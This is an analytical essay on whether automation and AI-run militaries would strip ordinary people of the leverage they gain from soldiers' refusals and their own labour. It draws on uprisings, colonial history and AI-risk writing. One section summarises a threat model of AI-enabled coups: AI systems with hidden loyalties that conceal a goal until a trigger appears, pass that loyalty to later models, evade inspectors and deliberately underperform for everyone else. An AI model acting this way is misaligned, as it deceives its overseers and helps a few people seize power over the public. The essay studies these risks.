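Rulers also have reason to want machines because depending on an army is dangerous. As the political scientist Milan Svolik explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012), police and security agencies handle everyday repression but lack the numbers and equipment to stop a crowd of several tens of thousands. Only the army can do that, and an army with the weapons and privileges to save a ruler can also overthrow him.

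Tunisia's president Habib Bourguiba and his successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, deliberately kept the army weak. They kept it small and poorly equipped and barred its members from joining even the ruling party. Cuba's governments after 1933, by contrast, could not keep order without the army. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill in 1936 to give the army a larger role in rural schools, the army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him.

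Between these extremes, rulers and generals bargain, and each side tests how far it can push the other. In *Contracting on Violence* (2013), Svolik finds that the army is most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the ruler can keep the army weak, and if it is very large, he gives the generals what they want, so they have no need to depose him. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite figures showing that the military was involved in almost half of the changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008.

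But this leverage belongs to soldiers, and it helps the public only when soldiers and the public want the same thing. Egypt's army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011. Svolik expected the army to clash with future elected governments, and in 2013 it removed an elected president. Security forces then killed hundreds of his supporters in a single day. NBER's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, a summary of an economic model, concludes that elites who build a strong army to prevent democracy make a later military dictatorship more likely. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the threat of coups by soldiers, which have also harmed the public.

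### Six uprisings

The table compares three uprisings in which the forces failed the government with three in which they held.

| Uprising | Forces the government relied on | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, 1917 | A garrison with many recent recruits | Fired on crowds, then mutinied | The tsar abdicated within days |
| Leipzig, 1989 | About 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen | Let about 70,000 people march | The Berlin Wall opened a month later |
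| Tunisia, 2011 | Police, backed by a small army | Police killed protesters, but the army did not rescue the president | Ben Ali fled the country |
| Beijing, 1989 | Army units from many parts of China | Killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands | The Communist Party kept power |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Mainly Sunni security forces, with Saudi support | Cleared the protesters' camp | The monarchy survived |
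| Myanmar, 2021 | A professional army that lived apart from civilians | Killed hundreds of people in the first months | The junta held the main cities but faced a civil war |

In Petrograd, then the Russian capital, men of the Volynsky Regiment shot dozens of demonstrators on 26 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used. They discussed the shooting in their barracks that night. The next morning they refused to go out again and killed their commander. They then went to neighbouring regiments, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the revolt. Rulers therefore cannot assume that troops who have fired on demonstrators once will do so again.

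Security forces in Leipzig backed down on 9 October 1989 without a mutiny. Some militiamen stayed at home, and three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Commanders waited for clear instructions from East Berlin, but none came in time, and they pulled their men back from a crowd much larger than they had expected. East German leaders also knew that Soviet troops, who had helped them in 1953, would not do so again.

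Svolik argues that Tunisia's army did not defend Ben Ali because his regime had neglected it. The army had few privileges to protect and little reason to risk a massacre for him. Svolik writes that its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused orders to help the overwhelmed police. Others have since disputed whether Ben Ali ever ordered Ammar to fire on protesters, but the army did not fight to keep him in office.

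The Chinese general Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Army, also refused to lead his men against protesters in Beijing in May 1989. Crowds stopped the first troops the government sent into the city. The government replaced Xu, whom it later imprisoned, brought in units from other regions and tried again two weeks after the first attempt. The 38th Army, under another commander, did much of the shooting. Xu's refusal did not spread because the government had time, other armies to call on and control over what soldiers heard.

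In Myanmar, several thousand soldiers and police deserted after the coup of February 2021, but they mostly left one by one, and no large combat unit changed sides. Many soldiers lived with their families on army bases, so a deserter could lose his home and put his family in danger. The army also ran its own businesses, schools and hospitals. The soldiers in Petrograd, by contrast, lived in a city full of strikers and heard their complaints every day.

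In each case where the government succeeded in using force, it could call on men who had little in common with the crowd, who had a lot to lose if the government fell, or who could replace those who refused. But we can't tell from six well-known cases how often soldiers refuse.

### How rulers make refusal less likely

Rulers try to create these conditions in advance. A footnote to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions one old method, recruiting enforcers from a different ethnic group so that they feel less sympathy for the people they control. Most of Bahrain's citizens are Shia Muslims, but its rulers are Sunni and have recruited many Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen into the security forces. When these forces struggled in 2011, Saudi Arabia sent 1,200 soldiers, whom Svolik credits with saving the monarchy.

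Soldiers may refuse to shoot people they see as their own but obey orders to shoot others. In occupied Poland in 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told about 500 men that they would have to shoot the Jews of the village of Józefów. He offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted at once, according to the historian Christopher Browning. The others were mostly middle-aged reservists, not fanatics. Human soldiers have therefore given weak protection to the minorities who needed it most, and automating the army would take less protection from those minorities than from the majority.

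Other rulers promote their relatives or members of their own sect. Svolik cites Saddam Hussein, who filled Iraq's security services with men from his home town of Tikrit, and Muammar Gaddafi, who gave the most sensitive posts in Libya to his family and tribe. In Syria, the Assad family favoured fellow Alawites, a small religious minority. Alawite officers had reason to fight hard in 2011 because they feared all Alawites would suffer if the regime fell.

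Rulers also use money to keep soldiers loyal. Roman emperors gave cash to their guards, and Svolik suggests that the companies run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies served the same purpose. Many rulers also keep an elite guard apart from the regular army, so that each can watch the other. But the force the ruler neglects may stand aside in a crisis, as Tunisia's army did.

Loyalty that rests on pay and fear can disappear. In late 2024, Syrian rebels took Damascus eleven days after starting an offensive. Many of Bashar al-Assad's soldiers were badly paid conscripts who abandoned their posts. He announced a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers four days before the city fell, but it did not save him, and his Russian and Iranian allies were busy elsewhere. A ruler with obedient machines would not need to keep paying for loyalty or checking that he still had it.

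### How much does refusal matter?

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They argue that this is partly because nonviolent campaigns make it easier for soldiers to defect. Soldiers facing an unarmed crowd can change sides without much fear of the protesters, whereas soldiers whom rebels are trying to kill have little choice but to fight. Shooting unarmed people may also disgust the government's own supporters and bring more protesters onto the streets.

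The gap between the success rates of 53 and 26 per cent probably exaggerates what peaceful methods achieve, because people may choose them mainly where they expect soldiers to refuse. Peaceful movements have also become less successful. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that only about a third of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, though violent ones had done much worse. Human soldiers still carried out the repression in that decade, so governments evidently found ways to defeat peaceful movements without autonomous weapons.

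People seem to consider the army when deciding whether to protest. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, ran an online survey experiment during Algeria's mass protests of 2019. Respondents who were reminded that the army consisted largely of conscripts expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They thought officers might want to defend the regime but ordinary conscripts would resist orders to repress protesters.

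Cebul and Grewal then looked at countries from 1945 to 2013 and found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year, after controlling for other factors that might explain both. Conscription was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success. Protesters facing conscripts seemed more inclined to choose peaceful methods, which supports the suspicion that Stephan and Chenoweth's comparison partly reflects where movements stay peaceful.

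Conscripts may be no more likely than volunteers to refuse to attack protesters. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) examined more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found no evidence that conscription made soldiers less likely to use violence against protesters, and governments with conscripts were more likely to send soldiers to protests. It found only weak evidence that soldiers were less violent where a larger share of the population served.

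Cebul and Grewal look at when large campaigns begin, while *Divided loyalty* looks at protest-days, most of which probably involved crowds that no government feared. Conscripts might obey on an ordinary day and refuse in a crisis, as the Volynsky Regiment did. Governments may also keep soldiers in barracks when they expect them to refuse, so the most important refusals might never appear in the data. Still, *Divided loyalty* is a good reason to doubt that drafting ordinary citizens is enough to stop an army from firing on them.

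The weapons a ruler has may matter more than who carries them. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traces the spread of 29 weapons useful for repression, from early rifles to combat helicopters, through all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary of the study, *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, the yearly chance of becoming a democracy is now about 1.3 percentage points lower for autocracies with the most advanced weapons than for those with the least advanced.

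Differences in the yearly chance of becoming a democracy add up over time. At an invented rate of 2 per cent a year, a poorly armed autocracy would have a 64 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within fifty years. At 0.7 per cent a year, the chance would be 30 per cent.

Frightened rulers may buy more weapons, which makes it hard to tell whether the weapons prevent democracy. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those that other countries had adopted, giving nearer countries more weight. In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) checked the results by giving newer weapons more weight and by leaving out one country, decade or region at a time, and the main findings held. But the method assumes that other countries' weapons affect a country's politics only through the weapons that country adopts, and Sen and colleagues found the evidence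 for this less clear with a different statistical test.

Wingender told Scientia, a science magazine, that better and cheaper arms let autocrats manage with "fewer loyal men". All 29 weapons still needed operators, who could refuse. In February 2011, two Libyan pilots flew their fighter jets to Malta and said they had refused to bomb protesters in Benghazi. A helicopter reduces the number of people whose refusal matters, and an autonomous weapon could reduce it much further.

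### Coups without accomplices

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person could seize a country, even an established democracy, without persuading any soldiers or officials to help. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup there has to find accomplices who think it can work.

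Their argument depends on two technologies that don't exist yet: AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors.

The most obvious risk is singular loyalty, in which military robots are loyal to one leader. An army that buys robots must decide whose orders they will follow. Forethought imagines a head of state who, during a tense stand-off with a rival country, insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but do not settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

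AI systems could also have secret loyalties, meaning they would appear to serve the army or government but serve someone else, such as the head of the company that developed them. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, though Forethought describes today's deceptions as basic and easy to discover. More capable AI might hide its loyalties better, but tools for detecting them would improve too.

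The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI much more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to find weaknesses in military systems and take control of those systems, or to design and build weapons in secret. If one company's AI had designed most of a country's military systems, many of them might share the same flaws.

Each risk factor makes the others worse. Suppose the head of a leading AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that obey only him. No employee is left to object when he tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation can pass the loyalty on to its successors. Because he alone has the most capable AI, outside inspectors may be unable to detect the hidden loyalty. The army then buys weapons built with these systems. Secretly loyal AI can also deliberately perform badly for everyone else,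 which widens his advantage.

A president who replaced his soldiers with robots would no longer fear his generals. But the robots could still turn against him if they were secretly loyal to someone else, so he would have to trust the people who built them and those who could hack them. Those people would gain some of the leverage that soldiers lose, but almost no one else would. Rulers worried about secret loyalty might delay automation or buy from several suppliers.

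Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, because armies are cautious and there will be pressure to make their systems follow the law. A machine trained to refuse illegal orders might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript, so the choice of rules for military AI matters. But the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each claim to be upholding it.

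There would also be a long period when machines fought but people still repaired, charged and armed them. These workers could refuse, and without maintenance the drones would soon stop flying. But they might be less likely to refuse than soldiers, because they would not have to look at the people the drones killed.

Dario Amodei makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He argues that AI would remove those limits. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. This is speculation about much more powerful AI, and he acknowledges that the drones used in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous.

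Amodei does not want democracies to give up such weapons, because he thinks they may need them against autocracies. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He heads a company that supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in democracies arming themselves with AI, though he also lists AI companies among the possible threats.

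Some people hope that rival powers with equally good AI would keep one another in check. Amodei replies that this might stop these powers from conquering each other but would not help their populations, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

### Revolts that never start

Most repression happens well before a ruler calls in the army. *Preventive Repression* (2018), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, starts from the observation that autocrats stay in power mainly by using security agencies to stop opponents from organising. The agents can also cause trouble for the ruler by demanding political influence or being corrupt.

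East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people, but could not stop the Leipzig marches. AI could do much of the Stasi's work with far fewer people. Amodei suggests that a powerful system could read all of a country's electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and find disloyal groups before they grow.

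Such surveillance would also make it harder for soldiers to refuse together. The men of the Volynsky Regiment needed a night of private conversation before they mutinied. A government that could monitor their barracks might have arrested the leaders before morning.

Autonomous weapons could deter people from protesting even if they were never fired. The Algerians in Cebul and Grewal's experiment were more willing to protest when they thought about the conscripts who might refuse to repress them. People who expected to face machines would have no hope of such a refusal, and many would probably stay at home. A ruler might then look popular and peaceful for years.

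### Can machines control a hostile population?

A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks this argument overestimates what robots can do. The commenter argues that winning battles is easier than governing the people afterwards, and that a government can get little out of a modern economy unless the population accepts its authority. Even if a ruler can identify opponents, that does not make it profitable to kill them. Guerrillas can also damage mines, pipelines and power lines faster than guards can protect them. The commenter concludes that no practical number of robots could hold a truly hostile country unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel most of its people.

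The same commenter estimates, without giving a source, that governments lose 5 to 20 per cent of such struggles. Stephan and Chenoweth's figure of 26 per cent for violent campaigns is somewhat higher, though they studied only major ones. Either level of risk would worry a ruler. Myanmar's generals crushed the protests in the cities in 2021, then lost control of large areas to armed groups and had to start conscripting young people in 2024.

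One commenter replies that a ruler needs the population's acceptance only while people matter to the economy. If robots do the work, the ruler can guard the mines and factories and ignore everyone else. This is a good answer to the claim that an unwilling population is worth little, because under full automation even a willing one would be worth little. A ruler with full automation would not need the soldiers, taxpayers and farmers that Myanmar's generals need.

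The reply is weaker against sabotage, since people whose work is worthless can still blow up a pipeline. In Nigeria, oil companies need little labour from most people in the Niger Delta, where much of the oil is. Between 2006 and 2009, militants there attacked pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, at times cutting national oil production by about a quarter. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty and began paying monthly allowances to tens of thousands of former fighters. The fighters won these payments by threatening something the government needed, but most people in the delta gained little.

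Better surveillance and autonomous guards might have stopped the militants, but nobody knows how well such defences would work against a whole population. Opponents could have cheap drones too. Another commenter points out that highly centralised governments tend to punish honest advice and to struggle when a leader dies. Robots would not obviously solve these problems.

The objection also makes an exception for rulers willing to kill or expel the population. So far, even these rulers have needed many people to do it for them. The men at Józefów show that rulers can often find such people, particularly when the victims are a minority. But an army might well refuse to destroy the population that its own families belong to. Machines that could not refuse would remove that obstacle, so the same change that makes the population less useful to a ruler would also make mass killing easier.

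A ruler would still need a reason to kill people, and sabotage could provide one. Paying people to leave pipelines alone might be much cheaper than killing them, as it was in Nigeria. But if mines and data centres were far from any city, a ruler would have less to fear from sabotage and less reason to pay.

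## What would protect people whom no ruler needs?

If people cannot withhold anything a ruler needs or threaten a revolt, any protection they keep has to come from law, property, conscience or quarrels among the powerful. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online post from 2023, argues that relying on these would be like expecting Adam Smith's butcher to give dinner away. In its example, 10,000 people own all the machines and trade with one another. They leave everyone else to fend for themselves because they gain nothing by including outsiders.

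The owners would not even need customers. In the discussion under the post, its author describes an owner whose taxes fund a basic income. The citizens spend this income on the owner's goods, so he gets his money back but has given the goods away. He would do better to trade them with another owner for something he wants.

In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that human labour will have no real economic value in the long run. He did not think this would leave people dependent on kindness, because governments collect taxes by threatening force and voters have formal power over governments. A state could tax the owners of machines or own the machines itself. Christiano also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive about 60 per cent of national income rather than nothing.

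He pointed out that power often lasts without any physical strength behind it. A shareholder has little more than a document showing that she owns part of a factory, and the workers could seize the factory. They don't, because they expect the police and the courts to side with her. A vote might protect a citizen whose work is worth nothing in the same way.

This is a good answer to the claim that power must follow usefulness. But a shareholder is safe largely because robbing her would take many people, each of whom would risk prison by moving first. The post's author replies that the owners of obedient machines would not have to persuade anyone to take that risk. Christiano accepts much of this. He says that governments now have an informal check because they need many people to cooperate, and that formal checks would have to replace it. He thinks they could, since a machine can follow the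 law more reliably than an official.

The two therefore disagree mainly about whether governments would write and enforce the new rules in time. Neither can point to a democracy in which work earned almost nothing. Christiano is right that the post's forecast is too confident, but its overconfidence is not evidence that democracy would survive.

### Votes and courts

Christiano expects a democracy where people's labour is no longer valuable to be more stable than past monarchies, because elections settle who rules next and fewer challengers have a plausible claim to power. AI could also give voters more control over the state by making it harder for officials to ignore the law.

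Any legal right depends on someone to enforce it. The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and good lawyers, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over their land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

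The Cherokee could not vote in American elections, while the white Georgians who wanted their land could. Citizens with votes would start from a better position than the Cherokee did. But Black Southerners had the vote too, and they were no longer able to use it once Washington stopped sending troops.

The post's author expects a slower decline, without a coup. A government would depend on the owners of machines to maintain its army and supply its offices, so politicians would listen to them more than to voters. Company owners already lobby governments, but today a government that gave them everything they wanted would face strikes and lose taxes on wages. If it no longer faced either consequence, voters could still remove it, but the owners would have strong reasons to influence what voters heard and which candidates they could choose.

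### A share of the machines

If work earned nothing, people could live on income from capital. Christiano thinks states could own or tax capital more easily than they could spread ownership among individuals. The current concentration of ownership supports his view, since the richest tenth of American households own almost 90% of the shares that households hold.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, worries that people who lost their savings could not recover if their labour were no longer valuable. At present they can earn more, he says in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He adds that ordinary savers could not buy shares directly in private companies such as Anthropic, so most people were missing one of the largest creations of wealth in history, even though nobody had planned to exclude them.

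In Alaska, the protection residents get from a shared fund depends on their votes. The state has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans like the dividend and vote, so politicians have kept paying it, though usually less than the old formula would give.

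Japan's samurai had a legal claim on the state but no such power over it. Carvalho mentions that they lost their position when conscripts with modern rifles could defeat skilled swordsmen. In 1876 the government replaced their hereditary stipends with bonds that paid most of them much less, and inflation soon reduced their income further. Conscripts defeated the samurai who rebelled in 1877. The government consisted largely of former samurai, so belonging to the same class as the rulers did not protect the rest.

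*The benevolence of the butcher* proposes giving people a share of control as well as income. Each citizen would hold a piece of a cryptographic key, and the machines would obey an order only if enough people contributed their pieces. If the threshold were 60 per cent, for example, 41 per cent of citizens could block an order by withholding their pieces, but no single person could. This would artificially replace the leverage people had lost. The scheme would fail if the government could build other machines that worked without the key, and the author doubts that it could extend beyond one country.

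### People who already depend on others

Rich countries spend a great deal on people who do no paid work. The table gives rounded averages for OECD countries, as shares of national income.

| Group | Public spending | Do they vote? | Who else has reason to protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | About 8% on pensions, plus much of the health budget | Yes, in large numbers | Workers who expect to retire |
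| Children | About 2% on family benefits and 3 to 4% on schools | No | Parents, and a state that wants future workers |
| Disabled people | About 2% on disability and sickness benefits | Often, but many of the most severely disabled do not | Relatives, and workers who could become disabled |

In the United States, pensioners have done better than children, although most children will work one day and most pensioners never will again. The reverse would be expected if governments protected people according to their economic value. In 1959, 35 per cent of Americans aged 65 or over were poor by the official measure, compared with 27 per cent of children. By the early 2020s the figures were about 10 per cent and 15 per cent. In 2021 Congress temporarily enlarged a tax credit for families, which helped bring child poverty down to 5 per cent by a broader measure. Congress let the increase lapse,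 which it would be very unlikely to do with pensions, and the child poverty rate rose to 12 per cent the following year.

This supports Christiano, since it suggests that votes can matter more than usefulness. But pensioners also have allies among workers, many of whom have parents on a pension and expect to draw one themselves. Under full automation, rulers would no longer need those allies' work.

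Severely disabled people provide a harder test, because some will never work or vote. American states commonly spend more than $200,000 a year on each resident of their large institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, and no ruler gets that money back. However, parents had to fight for much of the care. Children with intellectual disabilities gained the right to public schooling in Pennsylvania after a parents' association sued the state in 1971, and parents elsewhere used the case as a model.

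Nazi Germany killed people because it considered them a useless expense. Its propagandists told Germans how much a disabled patient cost them, and in 1940 and 1941 its officials gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens August von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon and warned that soldiers who came home disabled could be next. Hitler halted the gassings that month, probably in part because he needed the victims' relatives to go on working and fighting. Hospital staff then continued the killing less openly, with drugs and starvation. The protest drew on moral concern, but it partly succeeded because the regime needed the people who protested.

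In the discussion of the post, one commenter argues that the working poor sympathised with the elderly and the sick, who did not win their rights by going on strike. The post's author replies that sympathy is rarely enough, and that American slavery ended because of a war and because industrialisation had made it obsolete. This is only half right. Slavery was far from obsolete in 1860, when slave prices were close to their highest ever. Suppressing the Atlantic slave trade also cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, according to a 1999 estimate by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape. Most of the Africans this helped had no vote in Britain, no relatives there and nothing to offer in return.

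Foreign aid is a rough measure of how much people give out of concern for strangers in more ordinary times. In 2024 the rich donor countries gave about a third of one per cent of their national income, or roughly a sixtieth of what they spend on social programmes at home. Some of that aid also served their own interests, and in 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency. People seem willing to help those who have no power over them, but much less than they help people at home.

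### What generosity would cost

A little concern might be enough to protect people if they became cheap to support. Giving $10,000 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of present world output. If machines made the world economy ten times larger, the same payments would take less than 7 per cent of it, a smaller share than rich countries now spend on pensions. The economy would take 78 years to grow tenfold at 3 per cent a year, or nine years at 30 per cent. People who lost their jobs early in that period would need support while it was still expensive.

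A low cost gives the owners of machines less reason to refuse, but they would still need a reason to pay. At the share that rich countries now give in aid, the larger economy would provide each person with about $500 a year. World output would have to grow to about 200 times its present size for that share to provide $10,000 each a year.

The cost would also rise if the population grew. Duvenaud and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, think a guaranteed income would probably require limits on how many children people had, since every child would add to the cost without helping to pay it. A government that decided who could have children would have a great deal of power over the people it supported.

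Duvenaud expects the early years of an automated economy to go well for most people. Services would become better and cheaper, and people could live comfortably while the number of machines grew. He thinks the danger would come later, when the growing economy ran short of something people also need, such as land or power. He concedes that keeping people alive might remain very cheap and that he has no decisive argument that they would lose even a small share of the income.

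Such a shortage could arise if electricity use kept doubling, as a rough calculation shows. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Solar farms producing an average of 10 watts per square metre could supply all of this from about a quarter of one per cent of the world's land. If electricity use doubled every five years, then after forty years, or eight doublings, the farms would cover about 60 per cent of the land. Nuclear power or solar panels in space could delay the shortage.

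Growing food would then compete with computing for land. The cropland that feeds one person, about a fifth of a hectare, could provide 20 kilowatts of solar power for computers, while that person's food provides about a tenth of a kilowatt. Duvenaud imagines a future in which people who live quietly on an acre seem "criminally decadent", because the same acre could run millions of virtual beings. He compares this to the argument that property taxes are good because they push old people out of houses that are too big for them.

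Wiblin replies that people would probably have secured a share of the Earth by then. The rest of the solar system has far more energy and material, so machines would lose very little by leaving the planet's surface alone. Duvenaud asks who would promise to leave it alone. He compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A united government might protect the jungle, but without one, each landowner at the edge would gain by clearing a little more. Wiblin suggests that powerful groups could build an AI that all of them could inspect and trust to enforce an agreement. Duvenaud thinks this might work but fears that people will have lost their influence before anyone builds it.

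### When settlers wanted land but not labour

Carvalho suggests that the closest precedent for his worst scenario is what colonialism did to Indigenous societies. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) described colonies, such as those in Australia and North America, where settlers came for land and mostly wanted to replace the inhabitants rather than live off their work. He argued that this gave colonial societies a lasting drive to eliminate native ones, by killing people, removing them or absorbing them into the settlers' culture. He distinguished elimination from genocide but thought it had often led to genocide.

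Canada's history shows what could happen as Indigenous people became less useful to a colonial power. Greer (2019), in *Settler Colonialism and Beyond*, points out that the fur companies had no interest in getting rid of the people who supplied them. In 1680 the Hudson's Bay Company told its governor not to occupy land without buying it from the inhabitants. France and Britain each courted Indigenous nations as allies against the other.

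After Britain defeated the French in 1760, its officials "no longer felt obliged" to keep up their side of these relationships, according to the Government of Canada's *In Defence of their Homelands*. They cut the gifts of gunpowder and other goods that their allies expected. In 1763 a coalition of nations captured most of the British forts around the Great Lakes. The British resumed the gifts, and the king forbade settlers to move west of the Appalachians. The war gave these nations back some of the leverage they had lost when the French left.

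Indigenous warriors were valuable again in the War of 1812, when they helped Britain keep Canada out of American hands. But according to *Who won the War of 1812?*, an opinion article in Anishinabek News, the British had decided by 1830 that these allies were of no more military use, and took their lands through treaties. Many more settlers also arrived over the same period and wanted farms, so we can't tell how much of the land was lost because the allies had become less useful and how much because more settlers wanted it.

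Wolfe's critics object that many settler colonies do not fit his description. Sai Englert argues in *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (Developing Economics, 2020) that scholars who follow Wolfe have neglected places such as Algeria, South Africa and Mexico, where settlers lived mainly by exploiting Indigenous people. This objection weakens Wolfe's general theory, but it is consistent with the idea that usefulness gives some protection. South Africa's mine owners needed Black workers, so they had reason to keep them alive and nearby, but they gave them low wages and few rights.

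Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, also finds confusion in how the field uses "surplus populations", Karl Marx's term for people whom employers do not currently need. Marx thought the unemployed still served employers by holding wages down. Under full automation there would be no wages to hold down, so people without work would lose even that use.

Some Indigenous people have gained rights as their economic value fell. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied for decades on Aboriginal stockmen, whom they paid little or nothing. When owners had to pay them equal wages from the late 1960s, many hired fewer men, bought helicopters and drove whole communities off the stations. Yet Aboriginal Australians had gained the right to vote in federal elections in 1962, and a law of 1976 let communities in the Northern Territory claim back land. Australia needed their work no more than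 before, but it had courts, elections and many voters who had become ashamed of how the country had treated Aboriginal people. These gains came after settlers had taken most of the land they wanted.

The Cree of northern Quebec protected land that others still wanted. According to Greer, they won compensation in the 1970s for land lost to a huge hydroelectric project, and twenty years later they stopped the damming of the Great Whale River. They numbered only about 10,000, and the project hardly needed their labour. They succeeded partly by campaigning in New York, which cancelled a large contract to buy the electricity. They needed courts they could use, a press that would report on them and foreign customers who cared.

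### What happened to working horses

Horses also lost their work to machines. The number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to official figures cited by Southeast AgNet (2026). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a government study, found that the number of farm horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. A tractor could halve the cost per acre of some jobs.

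About two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules for work in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year. Slaughterhouses turned many of the animals that disappeared from farms into pet food. They took about 6 per cent of these animals in 1940 and about 40 per cent from 1948 to 1958.

Economists have used horses to explain why people might become unemployable even if there were always work for them to do. Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland was used to feed horses and mules, and farmers later used much of that land to grow food for people.

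The comparison with horses fails in several ways. Horses could not vote, own land, sue or rebel, and they belonged to the farmers who replaced them. They seldom live beyond thirty, so nearly all those alive in 1920 would have died by 1958 anyway. Their numbers fell largely because farmers stopped breeding them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so a ruler who wanted fewer people would have to interfere in their lives far more than a farmer did by not breeding a mare.

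Horses did not disappear either. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* reports that the number of American horses and related animals reached a low point in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, with 3.7 million on farms in 2002. Most owners now keep them for pleasure. Affection has kept some horses alive and comfortable, but only as many as people want to keep.

### Rivalry among the powerful

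One commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* hopes that rivalry could keep people safe. The commenter suggests that kings have often survived because everyone feared the struggle that would follow their removal. If many separate AI systems shared power, they might leave people in charge for the same reason. Rival human owners might also prefer an elected government to rule by one of their competitors.

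But rivals can settle their disputes at a weaker country's expense. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much, and by 1795 they had divided all of it. In Belgium's case, the great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839 because none of them wanted another to control it, and the guarantee held until Germany invaded in 1914. Rivalry protected the Belgians as long as each power gained more by keeping the others out than by sharing the country with them.

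People could lose out even if no rival wished them harm. Duvenaud argues that freedom and private property helped Western countries grow, but that once machines did the work, countries that let citizens take part in politics would probably be at a disadvantage. Citizens who lived on state payments could raise their income only by persuading the government to give their group more. Many would become full-time activists, and the government would keep giving in to whichever group was strongest at the time. The 80,000 Hours summary of its interview with him suggests that governments restricting civil liberties might then overtake those that preserved them.

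What it costs to support people is easier to estimate than the burden of their politics. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one invests all its income in more machines and grows by 30 per cent a year. The other spends 7 per cent of its income on its people, invests the rest, and grows by 27.9 per cent a year. After twenty years the first economy would be about 39 per cent larger than the second. If the first country grew by only 3 per cent a year and the second still spent 7 per cent of its income on its people, the gap would be about 4 per cent. Supporting people would therefore be a serious competitive disadvantage mainly when growth was very fast, which is also when that support would soon take a much smaller share of income.

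A country can also survive next to a larger one. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's, and Canada has kept its independence and its public health service. Generous countries could form alliances or agree with their rivals on a minimum standard of support, though compliance might be hard to check. Duvenaud's point about activism is harder to answer. Pensioners already press governments for money without making democracy unworkable, but they are a minority, and most other voters pay taxes on their work, so they have a reason to resist. If almost everyone lived on state payments, disputes over how to divide them could dominate politics.

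Canada's safety may depend partly on its people being useful. Strong countries usually gain more by trading with weak ones than by conquering them, because most of a modern economy's value comes from people's work and skills, which are hard for an invader to seize without destroying them. If all work were automated, more of the value would come from land, minerals and machines. An invader could seize these and use its own machines to exploit them, and would lose little if the inhabitants stopped trading with it or died.

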